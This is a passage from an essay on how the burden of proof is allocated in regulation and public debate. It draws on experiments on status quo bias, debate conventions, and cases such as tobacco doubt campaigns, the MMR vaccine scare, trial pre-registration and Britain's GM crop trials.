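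The covid vaccines support the same conclusion. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economics paper, estimates that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The makers still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the gain came from a shorter wait rather than from removing the burden of proof.

A regulator that bears the burden of proof can still succeed. A federal court upheld EPA's decision to designate some PFAS, a group of very persistent industrial chemicals, as hazardous under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. That law requires only that a substance "may present substantial danger", and the court rejected the argument that EPA had to be certain of harm, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. EPA bore the same burden with methylene chloride, but it faced a stricter standard and lost.

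Harris and Holm's objection that the risk-creator rule would halt progress is too strong. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, more than the yearly average before 1962, although companies now spend far more on research to develop them. Peltzman's weaker claim, that the rule prevents some valuable products, is well supported, but the size of the loss is uncertain. There is even less evidence on innovation in chemicals, and most of it comes from companies that pay for the tests.

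There is little evidence about the rule's most distinctive demand, that makers justify old products too. Legislators have nearly always protected products that were already on sale. The FDA took more than 20 years to review the drugs it had accepted before 1962, and most stayed in pharmacies in the meantime. The 1976 chemicals law exempted chemicals already on the market, and REACH gave companies up to eleven years to register them. So nobody has tried withdrawing a whole industry's existing products until their makers prove them safe.

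## How the allocation of the burden shapes a debate

A law can settle who must prove what, but most public arguments have no such rule, so people allocate the burden by habit. Experiments suggest that these habits help some speakers and options more than others.

### Who seems to have more to prove

Bailenson and Rips (1996), in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, asked people to read short disputes and choose the speaker with the greater burden of proof. Readers tended to choose whoever had spoken first. They sometimes assigned a lighter burden to a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?", although the challenge adds no evidence.

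To rule out the possibility that first speakers bear the burden of proof only because they make weaker claims, Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, wrote nine arguments on subjects such as abortion and baseball, each in two versions that differed only in which side began. They asked 48 students which speaker had more to do to prove their case. On average, the students chose a side 58 percent of the time when it spoke first and 42 percent when it replied, although readers who saw the claims in isolation had found the two sides about equally convincing. According to Bailenson (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments*, the effect in the earlier experiments did not depend on who had the last word.

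Opening claims also lost force when an argument followed them. Readers rated them 3.09 out of 7 in isolation, 2.67 in a two-sided argument, and 2.50 when only supporting claims from the same speaker followed. Apparently, people wonder whether a claim needs defending even when they see only arguments for it.

The participants were students reading six-line exchanges, and the effect may fade in a dispute that has lasted years. Dare and Kingsbury, who knew of this research, point out that people often misplace the burden, so their habits don't show where it belongs. Those habits may still be partly justified. Many argumentation theorists hold that people who merely put an option forward owe no proof until they recommend it, but Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, argue that proposers bear a burden too. If the experimental results apply to public disputes, a pesticide maker that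 announces its product is safe takes on a burden it might have avoided by waiting for critics to call the product dangerous.

### The pull of the current option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly in business schools, a set of imaginary decisions. In one, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students saw four possible splits with none identified as the current policy, while others were told that one of them was.

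| Split (cars, roads) | Share choosing it when it was current | When no split was current | When another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 52 percent | 18 percent | 16 percent |
| 60, 40 | 37 percent | 21 percent | 6 percent |
| 50, 50 | 32 percent | 21 percent | 24 percent |
| 30, 70 | 54 percent | 39 percent | 28 percent |

Every split was most popular when it was the present policy. Some of these groups had only about 20 students, but the pattern recurred across most of the questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised it with two equations. If a share n of people would choose an option in a neutral setting, 0.17 + 0.83n choose it when it is the status quo, and 0.83n choose it when another option is. It is as if one person in six always took the current option and everyone else chose as they would in a neutral setting.

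Between two equally popular options, the current one would win by 59 to 41. A reform would need underlying support from about 60 percent of people to get half the votes, and from about 80 percent to get a two-thirds majority. A formal presumption for the status quo may thus add to an advantage the current option already has.

Another question asked students to divide water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. Each learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, and their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. About a quarter of the difference between the predecessors' decisions carried over into the students'. This may be reasonable, since a predecessor may have had relevant information.

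Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, published their plans and then repeated two of the questions online with 311 Americans, and those two plus two more with another 316. They found the bias in choices of investments and jobs and, most strongly, in the safety budget, but not clearly in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest that changing the colour involves no cost or uncertainty, whereas someone weighing a new job may imagine costs that the question left out. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* raises another possibility, that the bias depends on how dissimilar the options are. Some of what looks like bias in policy disputes may therefore be reasonable caution about costs that nobody has listed.

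### When people accept a lack of evidence

The legal scholar Gaskins thinks a growing share of public argument has the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong", according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. In Hahn and Oaksford's theory, the strength of such an argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for evidence. People seem to judge these arguments in a similar way, since participants in a 2004 experiment that Hahn and colleagues summarise responded differently to an argument based on one test than to one based on 50.

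Hahn and colleagues then tested the form of argument in their picnic example, which infers that something is so because nobody has said that it isn't. They gave 72 students examples about a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. On average this form scored 3.4 out of 10. In the library example, though, it scored 6.2, while the more ordinary inference, that the library lacks a book because the catalogue has no entry for it, scored 4.0. People's acceptance of the argument seems to depend on whether they expect the record to mention exceptions. Disputes over new technologies seldom have a record that complete, so Gaskins's form of argument deserves little weight from either side.

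### What debate judges do with a tie

Competitive policy debate, which many American schools and universities teach, has a built-in presumption against change. The affirmative team proposes a change, usually a specific plan, and by convention must show that there is a serious problem, that present policy won't solve it and that the plan will. The negative team can win by defeating any one of these points. Judges must pick a winner, and one who finds the arguments exactly even votes for the negative. The affirmative speaks first and last, which debaters often describe as compensation for the burden.

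The convention becomes less clear when the negative team offers its own plan, since neither side is then defending the status quo. Some judges give the tie to whichever plan changes less, and others give it to the affirmative. Many judges compare the benefits and harms of the two positions and seldom need the presumption, because one side nearly always comes out slightly ahead.

A real legislature also needs a rule for ties. When a vote in the British House of Commons is tied, the Speaker by custom votes to allow further debate where possible, and otherwise against a change that has no majority.

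The duty to reply probably affects debates more than the rule for ties does. An unanswered argument stands, and refuting a claim takes longer than making one, so many policy debaters speak at several hundred words a minute to make more points than their opponents can answer. A company that faces forty separate allegations about its pesticide has the same problem as those opponents, even if the law puts the burden of persuasion on its critics.

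### Passing the burden and raising the standard

*Burden Of Proof* (1998) examines French television debates about astrology, parapsychology, UFOs and alternative medicine, in which supporters and opponents both tried to leave the burden of proof to the other side. The debates were hostile, and people in a friendlier discussion would probably have taken on the burden more willingly.

The same move had graver consequences before the Iraq war. In 2002 the UN Security Council required Iraq to account for its banned weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed them years earlier but could not produce full records. The US government treated the gaps as signs of hidden stocks, while opponents of the war said that Washington had to show the weapons existed. Inspectors visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, but the argument continued because each side could still say that the other had not met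 its burden of proof. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, so the missing records had shown only that Iraq could not prove its claim.

A side that is losing on the evidence can demand stronger evidence. In a report released in 1993, EPA concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and estimated that it raised the risk for a smoker's non-smoking wife by about 19 percent. Philip Morris then promoted "good epidemiology practices", under which scientists would treat any increase short of a doubling as too weak to rely on. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz documented the campaign in 2001 from the company's files. A pesticide that raised the rate of an illness from 1 to 1.9 percent among a million people would make 9,000 more of them ill, yet under such a rule scientists would discount the increase.

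The tobacco companies objected that EPA had reported its result on secondhand smoke with 90 percent confidence instead of the usual 95. EPA's reason was that active smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, so it needed to test only for harm and not for a protective effect. Changing a standard is easier to defend when the reason would have applied whatever the data showed. EPA's reason meets that condition fairly well, though the agency's case would be stronger if it had chosen the method before seeing the studies.

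### Reform in small steps

Reformers who bear the burden can divide a change into parts that each need little proof. Texas wanted to build an expressway through Brackenridge Park in San Antonio, but federal law protected parkland. In 1970 the US transportation secretary approved the two ends of the road and left the middle for later. A federal appeals court stopped the work in 1971 because building the ends would have left little choice about the middle. Congress then let Texas finish the road without federal money, and the expressway opened in 1978.

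Measuring every step from a fixed baseline makes it harder to avoid the burden of proof by splitting a large change into small ones. If a rule exempts any increase in pesticide use below 5 percent of the current level, ten consecutive increases of just under 5 percent raise use by about 63 percent without any justification. If the rule measured increases from the original level, the second one would already need a justification.

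Gradual reform can also be an honest way to gather evidence. In 1988 the United States introduced a two-year ban on smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours. It extended the ban to nearly all domestic flights in 1990 and to international flights in 2000. Opponents could reasonably have seen each step as a way to make the next one easier. But Congress could have stopped at any point, whereas the ends of the expressway would have made stopping costly.

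### Doubt and alarm

The side that doesn't bear the burden of proof gains from uncertainty and may be tempted to create it. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and brought in a public relations firm. Weeks later they told readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof of the link. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds had already told that company that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". A 1972 memo at the industry's trade association described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

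The burden of proof helped tobacco companies in court, where smokers had to prove that cigarettes had made them ill. Smokers filed about 800 claims between 1954 and 1994. The companies lost only two, and appeal courts overturned both verdicts. Another reason for the companies' success was that juries often blamed smokers for their own choices. Most of the companies' internal documents came out through lawsuits in the 1990s, which changed the companies' position considerably.

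When the defenders of a product have to show that it is safe, their opponents benefit from raising alarm. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield told reporters he could not support the combined vaccine until the issue was resolved. That put the burden of proof on the vaccine's defenders, although such a small study with no comparison group could hardly show that a vaccine causes autism. Wakefield had not told readers that lawyers preparing to sue the manufacturers were paying him.

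MMR vaccination among English two-year-olds fell from about 91 percent to 80 percent in the six years after Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. In 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no link. Some campaigners then blamed a mercury preservative, and later the number of vaccines that children receive. The paediatricians Jeffrey Gerber and Paul Offit described the sequence as "a tale of shifting hypotheses". The Lancet retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010.

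Neither case shows that people who raise doubts or alarms are usually wrong. Those who first warned about asbestos were right, and a company with a financial interest sometimes makes a valid criticism of a bad study. An interested party's motives are a reason to check its evidence more carefully, but we learn more about vaccines from the number of children in a study than from who paid for it.

### Forgetting one's own reasons

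Having the presumption can also weaken a side. Whately warns that people who have grown up with a belief have often never asked why they hold it. They start thinking about it only when somebody attacks it, and then they try to answer every objection, as if a single unanswered one were reason enough to give the belief up. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to space being completely full and objections to a vacuum, yet one of them must be true. Whately was writing about Christianity, and he thought that Polynesian converts, who had asked at the outset why they should accept it, often held it on better grounds than Europeans who had inherited it.

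The vaccine dispute fits this description. In the 1960s, before vaccination began, measles killed about a hundred people a year in England and Wales. By 1998 the disease was rare, and parents heard a new objection to the vaccine when the reasons for having it were no longer easy to see.

The psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested something close to Whately's warning in 1961. They chose beliefs that students had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged 12.6 when nobody attacked the belief and 6.6 after an attack. Agreement after the attack averaged 7.4 among students who had first reviewed arguments for the belief, and 10.3 among those who had instead seen some objections and the answers to them. Whately was apparently right that unchallenged beliefs are fragile, but seeing objections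 answered protected them better than reviewing the reasons for them.

### Agreeing on the terms in advance

Warning people about these habits and tactics probably isn't enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that students readily accepted that others had favoured the status quo but doubted that they had done so themselves. It is more promising to state the claim, the standard of proof, the default and a review date before the evidence arrives, since they are then harder to change to suit the result.

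The best evidence for stating claims in advance comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Researchers began registering their main outcome beforehand in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed too, including the care that comparison patients received, but registration probably explains a good part of such a large drop.

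Britain tested genetically modified crops that tolerate weedkiller before deciding whether to allow them to be grown commercially. From 2000 researchers grew beet, maize and spring rape on about 60 fields each, planting half of every field with the modified crop and half with an ordinary one. They had stated the hypothesis in advance and planned enough fields to detect a 50 percent difference in wildlife. The industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially during the trials. The 2003 results showed that wildlife did worse with modified beet and rape than with the ordinary crops, but better with modified maize. In 2004 the government refused the modified beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions.

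The trials answered the question they were designed to answer, and ministers acted on the result, although it did not entirely please either side. The wider dispute continued. Critics pointed out that farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban, so the comparison was with a status quo that would soon disappear. The company that made the maize being tested then abandoned it, saying that the government's conditions made it unprofitable.

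Review dates have a weaker record, partly because the policy under review has had time to become the status quo. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave US investigators new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, survived several more extensions and lapsed in 2020, when Congress couldn't agree on terms. An expiry date seems to matter most when a policy's supporters need a new majority to renew it and can't find one.

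Staged approval has a similar weakness. Since 1992 the FDA has let some drugs for serious diseases go on sale based on early signs of benefit, provided that the company later confirms the benefit. A 2024 study followed 46 such approvals for cancer drugs for more than five years and found that 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the drug's removal, and it stayed on the market until 2023. A delay that long could cancel much of the advantage of starting small with a pesticide that stays in rivers for years.

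Mexico avoided some of these problems when it introduced payments to poor families who kept their children in school. In 1998 it began the payments in 320 randomly chosen villages and left 186 others until later. This gave researchers a comparison group, which they lack for Australia's age limit for social media. School enrolment rose, and the programme survived when a different party won the presidency in 2000.
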